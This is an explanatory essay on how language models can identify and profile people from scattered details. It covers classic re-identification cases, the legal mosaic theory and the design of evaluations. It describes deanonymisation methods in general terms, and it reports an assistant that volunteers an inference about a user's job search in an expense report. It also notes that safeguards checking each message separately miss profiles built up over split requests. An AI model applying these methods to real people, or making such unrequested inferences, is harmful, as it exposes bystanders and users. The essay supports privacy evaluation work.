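# Measuring language models' capacity to identify and profile people from scattered data

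## How scattered details identify a person

Reconstruction means working out facts about a person, or who the person is, from details that each reveal little. It takes several forms. Attribute inference means working out a fact, such as an age or a home town, that the person's own text never states. Linkage means establishing that two records or accounts belong to the same person, with or without learning the person's name. Re-identification means attaching a real identity to a record from which the name has been removed. Someone can also combine the results of these methods into a profile. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the problem in databases for more than half a century. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this with ordinary prose, and the methods for measuring how well they do it draw heavily on the older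 research.

### Direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and auxiliary data

A name with an address or a phone number is a direct identifier: anyone who holds it can contact the person without learning anything more. Organisations that share records about people, such as hospitals passing data to researchers, usually delete these fields and treat what is left as anonymous. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, called this "a common incorrect belief". The remaining fields often include a postcode, a birth date and a sex. None of them picks anyone out alone, but together they may fit only one person. Details like these are quasi-identifiers. (Sweeney kept the word for the whole combination; other writers use it for the ingredients too.)

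Quasi-identifiers become dangerous when someone can match them against a second source that includes names. This outside information is called auxiliary data, and it can be very cheap. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital datasets of the time often listed the last three alongside the patient's diagnosis, so anyone with both sources could use those fields to put names to diagnoses. This works because five postcodes, two sexes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, enough for nearly all of Cambridge's 54,805 voters to have a unique one.

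Pseudonymous accounts raise a looser form of the same problem. An invented name on a forum such as Reddit reveals nothing about the account's owner by itself, but it links everything the owner has posted under it. Any reader can see a complaint about a commute and a remark three years later about a sick dog on the same page.

### Narrowing a city to one resident

Suppose the author of a pseudonymous account lives in a city of one million people and has also let slip an occupation, a rough age and a hobby over the years. The shares below are invented.

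| What a reader learns | Share of residents | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | all | 1,000,000 |
| Teaches chemistry | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| Is between 35 and 39 | 1 in 10 | 50 |
| Sings in a choir | 1 in 50 | 1 |

Each detail is harmless alone because it fits many people. The city has 500 chemistry teachers, 100,000 people in their late thirties and 20,000 choir singers, but few people who fit all three descriptions.

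The last column comes from multiplying the shares, which is valid only if the traits are independent, meaning that each is as common among the people still left as in the whole city. The traits may well be dependent. If chemistry teachers of that age join choirs at five times the usual rate, five people remain instead of one, and if they hardly ever sing, the author is probably the only one left. The last step should use the share of singers among chemistry teachers in their late thirties, but nobody publishes that figure. Sweeney describes a real case of dependence in a Chicago postcode that consisted mostly of a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65. A birth date in 1954, unremarkable almost anywhere else, was nearly enough to identify someone there.

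In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reviewed a jury trial in which the prosecutor had multiplied the supposed frequencies of several of a couple's characteristics to reach odds of 12 million to one. According to Time's *Trial by Mathematics*, the court called the figure "wild conjecture" because characteristics such as the man's beard and the couple being interracial overlapped. The court also said that no equation could prove that only one such couple lived in the Los Angeles area.

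The court's remark about there being only one such couple also applies to the chemistry teacher, because an expected count of one does not guarantee that exactly one person fits. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the formula for the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination of details. It is $(1-p)^{n-1}$, where $p$ is the probability of the combination and $n$ is the size of the population. With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at one million, that chance is about 37%, and an investigator who picks at random among everyone who fits would be right about 63% of the time. One more independent detail, shared by a tenth of residents, raises these figures to roughly 90% and 95%.

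The same calculation makes the best-known re-identification less certain. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released the hospital records of state employees without names, and the governor assured the public that this protected patients. Sweeney, then a graduate student, looked for the governor's own records. Ohm (2010) recounts in *Broken Promises of Privacy* that six people in Cambridge shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and one of those men lived in his postcode. Rocher and colleagues later estimated that a match on birth date, sex and postcode had a 77% chance of being correct, and that this would have risen to 99.8% if the records had also listed the number of children.

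### The early results

Sweeney then estimated from 1990 census summaries that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique by five-digit postcode, birth date and sex. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county. The well-known 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He was not certain why his result differed from Sweeney's, but suspected the coarse age bands in the 1990 postcode data. He also found that the unique share falls to 0.2% with only the year of birth instead of the full date, which shows how much depends on the precision of a detail.

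Two data releases in 2006 showed that people could be identified from more than demographics. That summer the internet company AOL published about 21 million searches from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced each username with a fixed number so that researchers could follow one user's searches over three months. Within days, two newspaper reporters connected an account to a name. Some bloggers had argued that the release harmed nobody because no one had yet done this. According to Ohm, the reporters noticed one account's searches for local tradespeople, for home sales in a particular housing development and for several people with the same surname. These led them to a woman who confirmed that the searches were hers. The clues were in free text that people had to read, and no field in the data was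 a quasi-identifier in the census sense.

In October of the same year, the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm scores every record by how closely its ratings and dates agree with what the outsider knows. Matches on rarely rated films count for more because they are less likely to occur by chance. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations; otherwise it reports no match. Given eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, it identified 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate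 to within three days were enough to identify 68%.

Those percentages come from a simulation in which the researchers drew the outsider's knowledge from the Netflix data itself and added errors. In a much smaller test with outside data, they used ratings that a few dozen people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database, a film site, and matched two of those people to Netflix records. The best record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next in one case and 15 in the other, but Narayanan and Shmatikov could not check the matches against known identities and offered them as a proof of concept. The matches illustrate the harm, because the researchers started with opinions that a person had chosen to publish and reached a full private viewing history, with strong hints about politics and religion.

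Their analysis also explains why a large candidate pool, the set of people among whom the right match must lie, protects a person less than one might expect. Suppose that each detail, drawn at random from the target's record, rules out nine in ten of the remaining wrong candidates. After $m$ details, a pool of $N$ people contains about $N/10^m$ wrong candidates. Seven details leave an average of 0.1 wrong candidates from a pool of a million, and eleven leave 0.08 from a pool of eight billion, so a pool eight thousand times larger requires only four more details. Looking back a decade later in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) wrote that 33 bits of information, equivalent to 33 yes-or-no answers that each halve the number of candidates, are enough to single out anyone on Earth. They traced the underlying idea back at least sixty years. In their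 view, the quantity of data about each person had since grown so much that blurring a few fields was now useless as a defence.

For example, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of location records from 1.5 million mobile-phone users, with each position recorded to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Coarser data gave little protection, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would still single out about four fifths as many people. The percentage depends on the population. In Shenzhen, where people made fewer calls, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75%.

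The 87%, 99% and 95% figures are not attack success rates but the shares of people whom an attacker could single out if the attacker already had the right auxiliary data. The only confirmed or near-certain identifications in these cases are of a governor, one AOL user and two film raters.

### Why the attacks stayed rare

Part of the reason is that each attack needed something scarce. Sweeney's join and the Netflix algorithm needed structured data with the same fields in both datasets, and the Netflix attack also needed a purpose-built scoring method. The AOL case needed reporters with time to read and follow leads. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that re-identification was always possible but was held back by the expertise, tailored algorithms and laborious checking it required. The usual name for this protection is practical obscurity. It covers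 people whose details are all public, as long as nobody thinks piecing those details together is worth the effort.

Pseudonymous accounts used to be hard to identify because forum posts, unlike database records, have no shared columns to match. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, note that skilled investigators saved their time for high-value targets. Language models can do much of this work in three steps. First, they extract facts from free text, including ones the author only implied, such as a region suggested by spelling and a reference to the weather. Next, they search for candidates, either by running web queries or by comparing a summary of the account with summaries of many thousands of other profiles. Finally, they check each candidate against all the clues and drop those that contradict one. The database methods had no equivalent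 of the first step, and they did the last by comparing scores.

Lermen and colleagues say that language models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, but for less money. Their web-searching system cost between one and four dollars per profile. Ko and colleagues found that general-purpose AI agents could repeat both the Netflix matching and the AOL tracing without custom methods. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. How far that is true depends on how many people such a system identifies and how often it names the wrong person.

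### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people whom it identifies correctly. Suppose a system is given 100 pseudonymous accounts whose owners can all be found in principle. It names an owner for 40 of them and abstains on the other 60, and 36 of the names are right. Its precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and its recall is 36 out of 100, or 36%. Each of the four wrong names lowers the precision and may also lead someone to mistake a bystander for the author of another person's posts.

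Real counts are less certain, as in the attempt by Sweeney's team to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public research database, from their postcode, birth date and sex. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 volunteers had given all three details and that Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variant first names as matches. Precision was therefore 97%, and recall was about 40% (about 234 correct names out of 579). But *How unique am I?*, a page on Sweeney's own AboutMyInfo site, gives the accuracy as a range from 84% to 97%, and at the lower end recall drops to about 35%. The denominator is also uncertain, because some of the 579 may not have appeared in any public record. No method of this kind could have found them, so recall among the rest would be higher.

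A system can raise its precision, at the expense of recall, by requiring more confidence before it names someone. If the system with 100 accounts did this, it might name only 20 people and get 19 right, which would raise precision to 95% and lower recall to 19%. The Netflix algorithm applies this kind of threshold by requiring the best match to beat the runner-up by a margin. Lermen and colleagues report recall at a stated precision, such as 90% or 99%, because a system that guesses freely can identify many people correctly while also naming many wrong ones.

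## The legal theory that a collection can harm where its parts do not

An investigator can single out a chemistry teacher who sings in a choir by combining details that each narrow the pool of candidates. Whether that wrongs the teacher is harder to say, because each detail was harmless and the teacher chose to post it. American courts have faced versions of this problem since the 1970s. The mosaic theory is the argument that a collection of items can reveal more, and so do more harm, than the items taken one by one. Government lawyers first used it to keep records secret. Defendants and judges later used it to challenge government surveillance, and in 2026 it came up in a dispute over what the US military may do with a language model.

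### Secret files and public records

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to exemptions. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted the names of people and institutions that had done research for MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court let the agency withhold them. It reasoned that a detail with no obvious importance may reveal something important to a foreign intelligence service that already holds related information. Statisticians would call that related information auxiliary data. Judges cannot see what the foreign service holds, so the Court told them to defer to the head of the CIA.

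That deference makes the argument very hard to test. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepted that adversaries combine fragments of information but objected to how agencies used this argument after the September 2001 attacks. Agencies did not have to identify the other pieces or explain how they would fit together, so their claims could not be disproved. The argument also had no clear limit, because almost any record might be a piece of something. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. A warning that a language model "could" build a dangerous profile from harmless facts has the same weakness until someone specifies the facts, the auxiliary data and the result.

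Four years after *Sims*, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to protect an individual in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, a list of arrests, charges and convictions. Much of this information is already public in courthouses or police stations. The Court still let the FBI withhold the rap sheet, because anyone else would have to search files across the country for what the FBI's computers held in one place. The justices called the interest at stake "practical obscurity", a phrase that writers now also apply to pseudonymous accounts.

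### Judging a month of tracking as a whole

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and most disputes are over what counts as a search. If the police do something that is not a search, the Amendment does not apply and they need no warrant. Since the 1960s, the main test has been whether officers intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Two older rules leave most scattered data unprotected under this test. People have no such expectation in what they show the public, such as a car on a road. Under the third-party doctrine, they also have none in records they hand to a business, such as a bank.

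Courts traditionally decide whether a search occurred by judging one act at a time, which Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the sequential approach. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court judges the moving and the writing separately. If no single step is a search, neither is the whole investigation, however long it lasts. Judges who accept the mosaic theory consider the steps together and may find that they amount to a search even if no single step does.

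Courts have considerably changed their approach to the tracking of people's movements between a 1983 case about a radio beeper and the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

| Decision | Data | Duration | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Knotts* (Supreme Court, 1983) | Beeper that helped officers follow a car | One journey of some hours | Not a search |
| *United States v. Maynard* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) | GPS device on a car | 28 days | A search, judged as a whole |
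| *United States v. Jones* (Supreme Court, 2012), the same case on appeal | The same | 28 days | A search, because officers trespassed on the car; five justices also objected to the long tracking |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (Supreme Court, 2018) | Phone-tower records | 127 days from one carrier; an order for 7 days from another | A search at seven days or more; shorter periods left open |
| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (Fourth Circuit, 2021) | Aerial images of about 90% of the city | About 12 hours a day, kept for 45 days | Using the images is a search |
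| *Chatrie v. United States* (Supreme Court, 2026) | Google's record of phone locations | 2 hours | A search, with no minimum duration |

In *Maynard*, every journey took place on public roads, so under *Knotts* no single journey was private. The appeals court gave two reasons for treating the month differently. First, nobody on the street would ever see all of one person's journeys for four weeks, so the driver had not really exposed the whole to anyone. Second, the whole revealed more than its parts, since weekly visits to a bar or a church show a habit that one visit does not. The judges cited *CIA v. Sims* for the second reason, using the government's own argument for secrecy against it. Kerr named the approach in a blog post on the day of the decision.

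When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*, the majority avoided the issue by ruling that attaching the device was a trespass. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, would have held that long-term tracking is a search and short-term tracking is not. He thought police had surely crossed the line before four weeks but did not say when. He argued largely that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and that people had reasonably relied on that. This is practical obscurity applied to movements instead of court files. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements, and added that even brief tracking can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer.

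### Kerr's objections

Kerr agreed that cheap surveillance upsets the balance between police power and privacy, and that courts may have to restore it. But he objected to restoring it by considering separate acts of surveillance together, because judges would first have to answer many questions.

It is unclear which standard courts should apply. The *Maynard* judges considered what a stranger might see, Alito what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor what the government could learn. The same month of data could pass one test and fail another. It is also unclear when the harm occurs. Police might collect a year of records and never look at them, or collect them innocently and run an intrusive analysis later.

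A court applying this theory must also decide which surveillance to group together, such as whether to count GPS data with camera footage and phone records. It must decide how long the surveillance has to last, and on what scale, before the theory applies, and whether 28 days of continuous tracking counts the same as an hour a day over a much longer period. If two police forces each follow a suspect for a week without telling each other, the court must decide whether to add the two weeks together.

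The theory would also complicate warrants and the exclusion of evidence. A warrant must describe what officers will search, which is hard when they are looking for a pattern that does not exist yet. If tracking starts legally and becomes illegal on a later day, a judge must decide whether to exclude evidence from the first day as well. Kerr expected courts to take many years to settle these questions, by which time the technology would be obsolete. He also worried that constitutional rulings would discourage legislatures from writing better rules. He proposed instead that courts treat certain steps as searches no matter how long they last, as the Supreme Court did with eavesdropping on a phone booth in *Katz v. United States* (1967).

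Alito had partly answered this in *Jones*, saying that courts can recognise clear cases without drawing an exact line and that officers who are unsure can ask for a warrant. That may be enough for policing, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to write a rule in advance.

### A threshold from machine learning

*When Enough Is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) proposes that a collection of data becomes a mosaic once it allows predictions above a chosen level of accuracy. Researchers can test for this by training a program on people whose traits they know, giving it location or phone records for new people, and measuring how its accuracy changes as the records get longer. Without a warrant, collecting enough records to exceed the chosen accuracy would normally be an unreasonable search.

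Bellovin and colleagues had some evidence that accuracy jumps instead of rising smoothly. In a 2012 study of mobile-phone data they cite, the accuracy of guesses about ethnicity barely changed for five weeks, rose sharply, levelled off, and rose sharply again after 28 weeks. Guesses about the identity of a person's partner improved dramatically after five days. Researchers in a Nokia competition had estimated gender, marital status, occupation and age from location history alone. Bellovin and colleagues suggested combining such results with formal privacy measures such as k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others.

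This is probably the closest that the legal debate has come to measuring attribute inference, and it makes one of Kerr's grouping questions empirical. But it cannot yield a single threshold, because five days, five weeks and 28 weeks are all candidates, depending on the trait and on which jump in accuracy a court prefers. Bellovin and colleagues concede that reasonable people may dispute the right level of accuracy. They also want the rule to account for future algorithms running on old data. If it did, the amount of data the police could collect would shrink as software improved, even if their collection practices stayed the same.

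Kerr's earlier article already contained the main replies. He argued that probabilities are a poor basis for deciding which expectations of privacy are reasonable when technology is involved, and that the technology would change before judges settled the rules. His question about the standard also remains open, because although an experiment can find the week in which a program becomes good at guessing ethnicity, someone still has to argue that guessing ethnicity is the harm the Fourth Amendment should prevent.

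### From seven days to no minimum

In *Carpenter*, police investigating a string of shop robberies obtained a suspect's phone-tower records, which logged his position about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Supreme Court gave several reasons for calling this a search. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. The records cover everyone, so police can retrace the movements of someone nobody suspected at the time, at almost no cost. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because anyone who carries a phone can hardly avoid producing such records.

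In *Carpenter*, the Court limited its ruling to seven days or more of data, and Justice Kennedy, dissenting, called the cutoff arbitrary. The length of the data in that case is still disputed. In the *Chatrie* opinions eight years later, Justice Alito compared two hours with *Carpenter*'s 127 days, and Justice Kagan answered that the right comparison was seven days.

The Baltimore case tested the theory on much cruder data. Planes photographed the city every second in daylight, at a resolution that showed a person as a single pixel. An appeals panel first treated this as only short-term tracking of people in public, but the full court disagreed by eight votes to seven. Police could follow a dot to a house, compare its path with cameras and licence-plate readers on the ground, and identify the person. The majority therefore judged the images by what officers could deduce from them together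 with other sources, as a security researcher would when assessing a dataset stripped of names.

*Chatrie* began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in 2019. The police had no suspect, but the robber had appeared to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes and to within about 20 metres. Google first gave them traces without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. The officers then chose three and received their names. The procedure resembles re-identification, with details of the crime as auxiliary data, except that Google already had the names. Justice Jackson noted in a concurrence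 that three of the nine traces showed journeys to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

On 29 June 2026, five justices of the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal too little to matter. A sixth, Justice Gorsuch, reached the same result by treating the data as the user's property. Kagan wrote for the majority that two hours can include a political rally or a visit to an abortion clinic. She added that whether something is a search has never depended on how much it reveals, so an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The police had also picked their two hours with hindsight from a record of everything, so they had more power than the short extract suggests.

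Kagan also pointed out that a time limit would have strange results. If requests for six hours of data were exempt, an officer might request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and state and federal investigators might each claim a separate allowance. Kerr had raised these grouping problems, and a majority opinion now cites them as reasons not to count hours at all.

The Court followed the method Kerr had recommended but reached a different result. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) had urged the justices not to rely on the short duration of the data or on the missing names at the early stages. He still thought there was probably no search, because users had chosen to turn on Location History. In *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he later called the ruling surprising and expansive.

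Lawyers disagree about what is left of the mosaic theory. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, says the decision may end the theory in practice, since a court that protects two hours of data has little reason to add up days. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* treats the ruling as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removes the time limit. Both readings seem right for phone locations. Courts no longer need to count hours of that data, but the majority still reasoned from aggregation, objecting to a database from which officials could reconstruct anyone's movements.

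The majority ruled only on phone locations, so the old questions remain for other kinds of data. Alito asked in his dissent whether police now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, all of which can be as revealing as location data. He noted that one company may hold several of these records and has reasons to merge them.

The Supreme Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Mealey's reported on 20 October, in *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), that the appeals court had scheduled a hearing. Alito expects the conviction to stand either way, because the officers relied on a warrant in good faith. Google has moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

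### Private users and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments and those who act for them. An employer, a stalker or a stranger with a chatbot subscription can assemble a profile without conducting a search in the constitutional sense. *Reporters Committee* does not restrain them either, because it only allows an agency to withhold its own compilation. Other laws, such as those against stalking, may apply. The European Union's data protection regulation covers companies but exempts purely personal or household activity. Its preamble contains an idea close to practical obscurity. Whether data count as personal depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, including the cost, the time and the available technology. Anonymous data can therefore become personal data when identification takes less money or time.

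Governments can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Data brokers collect location records from phone apps and sell them, and US agencies have bought them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. Supporters of this view argue that nobody compels the seller, that app users agreed to share the data, and that the government should be free to buy what any company can. Critics reply that a month of someone's movements reveals the same things whether the police demanded the data or paid for it. In a report released in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence pointed out that police generally need a warrant to get one person's location history from a phone company, while similar data on millions of people are openly for sale. The House of Representatives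 passed a bill to close this gap in 2024, but it did not become law.

*Chatrie* can be cited on either side of the question of whether police intrude on a person's privacy when they buy information, although the case did not involve a purchase. Kagan wrote that police intrude when they "demand the information", which suggests that buying it might be different. But she also rejected the idea that people who use a phone normally share private information that companies may then freely pass on to the government, which suggests that it might not be.

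This gap became an issue for language models in early 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had supplied the Pentagon under terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the demand in a public statement on 26 February. His argument against surveillance was in effect the mosaic theory. He said that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that if this was legal, it was because the law had not caught up.

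Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. A serious argument supports their position, which is that voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither has the same control over a company's terms of use. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Those rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so they did not settle whether assembling purchased data is a search.

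The Pentagon's assurance only partly addresses Amodei's concern, because it covers only what already counts as illegal surveillance. If buying data is not a search, assembling it may be lawful, and a contract for all lawful uses would then permit what Amodei feared. Amodei's argument depends on a factual claim about what models can assemble, but the statement included no measurement of how completely or accurately Claude could do it.

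### What the cases offer an evaluator

A measurement could test that factual claim, and the court cases help with its design. The *Maynard* judges assessed the collection as a whole. An evaluator can apply this approach to a language model by comparing what it works out from all the fragments with what it works out from each one alone, and can report the difference as the combination gain.

The evaluator also has to decide what belongs to the collection. Kerr's questions apply with little change. The collection could cover one account or several, one conversation or twenty, and the model alone or with a search engine. A user who spreads a request over several chats is like the officer who requests six hours of data, waits thirty minutes and requests six more. A safeguard that checks each message separately takes the sequential approach, so it will miss a profile that someone builds from innocent-looking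 questions. A test made up of single questions will not detect this failure.

Any cutoff for dangerous capability has to come from evidence about accuracy, cost and harm. Its justification must name a trait, state an accuracy and explain why that accuracy matters, as Bellovin and colleagues attempted to do. The court cases don't provide a number that evaluators can use. In sixteen years, courts went from 28 days to seven days to no minimum, without measuring what any of these periods reveals. Having no minimum is workable for the police because they can still ask a judge for a warrant, but an evaluator who adopted the same rule would have to count every model that can summarise a CV as dangerous.

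## Choosing the outcome, the attacker and the test cases

Before running a model, an evaluator has to decide what counts as success, what the simulated attacker knows and can do, and whose data to use. Different choices can produce very different scores for the same model.

### Attributes, links, names and profiles

An evaluation can test for four outcomes: the model infers an attribute, links two accounts, names a person, or compiles a profile. A model can achieve one of these and fail at the next, or achieve a later one without the earlier ones.

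Suppose the invented chemistry teacher who sings in a choir has two pseudonymous accounts. She writes about lessons and rehearsals on one and about living with epilepsy on the other. From the first account, a model correctly infers her age group and city. The attribute inference succeeds, but about 50 chemistry teachers of that age live there, so the model has not identified her. These inferences also provide no information about the second account, which never mentions school.

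But both accounts complain about the same cancelled concert in the same unusual words. A model that detects this can link the accounts, and anyone who reads the result learns that the teacher has epilepsy, though still not who she is. To name her, the model needs a public page that ties these details to a person, such as a concert programme that lists the singers and their jobs. Without one, it will fail however good its inferences were. But if she once posted a sentence from a speech that her school published under her name, a single search could identify her, even if the model had not inferred her age.

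The model might also find the right name and then add a namesake's court record to the profile. A profile that leaves out the name can still do harm, because a colleague who read about a chemistry teacher with epilepsy in that choir would know who she was. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) instructed models not to identify the people in a set of interviews. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in detail, with information such as occupation and institution.

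Some benchmarks don't separate these outcomes. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tests tools that remove identifying details from text. A model infers attributes from the cleaned text. If it doesn't recover a direct identifier, the benchmark estimates the probability that those attributes lead to the right person. A record counts as re-identified if that probability is above one in five. The threshold matches k-anonymity with groups of five, a common standard for releasing data. A record whose attributes fit four people therefore counts as re-identified, even though the model hasn't named anyone and a guess would be wrong three times out of four.

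The wording of the question matters too. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied what an eavesdropper could learn about a company from its AI research assistant's web searches. They scored three outcomes, in increasing order of concern: guessing what the assistant was researching, answering specific questions about the company's private documents, and stating true private facts without being given a question. They note that the second slightly overstates the leak, because the questions point to connections the eavesdropper might have missed. For the same reason, "Does this person have epilepsy?" is an easier test than "What can you tell about this person?"

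### What the attacker knows and wants

Lermen and colleagues distinguish three aims. Someone who wants to expose an anonymous critic starts from an account and looks for its owner. A stalker may start from a known person and look for their hidden accounts. Others may want to connect all of one person's accounts, whether or not they can name the person.

It also matters whether the attacker wants one particular person or anyone they can find, because low recall is reassuring only in the first case. A system that correctly names one account owner in twenty would usually fail to identify a stalker's single target, but a fraudster who ran it on 100,000 accounts would get 5,000 correct names.

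Ko and colleagues vary the user's request in InferLink, a benchmark that gives a model two small tables, one with identities and one without, that share exactly one person. In one version, the user names a customer and asks the model to find that customer in the anonymous table. In another, the user asks for anyone who appears in both tables. In a third, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and never mentions identification. The tables stay the same, so differences in the results should come from the request.

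The third version needs no attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. The assistant sees a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. In the report, it suggests that the user may be looking for another job, which nobody had asked about. A test made up only of explicit requests would miss this failure. It could also give a good score to a model that refuses to identify people when asked but identifies them during other work.

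An evaluator also chooses the attacker's background knowledge and effort. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) defines attackers at three strengths. The weak one has a few basic facts about each candidate, the medium one has fuller descriptions, and the strong one also uses a language model to extract clues from the document. Adding the language model improves the attacker's method, so an evaluator measuring the effect of background knowledge should vary the two separately. The paper also treats the number of queries the attacker may make to the model as a resource to vary.

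*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) found that rich background knowledge and pooling predictions from several runs both helped, although it tested only one model. A test with a single run and no background knowledge will therefore probably understate what a determined attacker could do. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) instead gave the attacking model a correct plan for collecting the pieces of information, to approximate the most that could leak if the attacker planned perfectly. Either kind of test is reasonable as long as readers know which one produced the result.

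Finally, the evaluator has to decide where the model will look. In a closed-pool test, the model chooses from a fixed set of candidates or abstains. In an open-web test, the model must find the person without a candidate list, usually with a search engine, and the evaluator must block its access to the answers. Wen and Li drew their test subjects from a Reddit forum where users introduce themselves and answer questions, so they removed that forum from the search results. They also limited each model to ten searches per interview.

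A closed-pool test needs a pool size and a match prior, which is the probability that the person sought is in the pool, before considering any evidence. Lermen and colleagues set the match prior to 100% in most of their experiments and called this the best case for the attacker. Someone trying to identify a real account will rarely know that its owner is among the candidates.

### Four sources of test cases

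An evaluator needs to know the right answers to score a model, but nobody else knows the answers for the people who hide their identity most successfully. Researchers have four main ways to work around this problem.

| Source | How the evaluator knows the answer | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts whose owners linked them, with the links removed | The owner published the link | The owners were not hiding |
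| One person's history split in two | Both halves come from one account | The halves are unusually alike |
| Synthetic text about real or invented people | The evaluator chose the person | The clues depend on how the evaluator generated the text |
| Real anonymous records | Someone checks each proposed match by hand | Checkers can confirm only people with a public trail, and never see the misses |

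For the first kind, Lermen and colleagues collected accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model then removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. If the model misses even one username, the case becomes trivial, but if it edits too heavily, it removes clues that a real pseudonymous account would contain.

The larger problem is that people who link an account to their CV have little reason to be careful about what they say there. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on ordinary profiles. Even if they are right, precision would not carry over. Suppose a system names 500 of 1,000 self-linked owners correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 91%.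 If it finds only 100 of 1,000 more careful people and still makes 50 wrong guesses, its precision falls to 67%.

Splitting each user's history in two provides thousands of pairs known to belong to the same person. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts by community in one test and by date in another. In the date test, they left a year between the halves so that the model could not match them by the same news or a passing episode in the user's life. But both halves come from one account, whose owner had no reason to disguise the connection. Someone who opens a second account to discuss epilepsy may carefully avoid mentioning their school or choir. Selecting certain users can also make the test easier. For the community split, which used film forums, the researchers kept only people who had mentioned at least one film in both halves. Matching the halves also doesn't produce a name,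 so split histories test only linkage.

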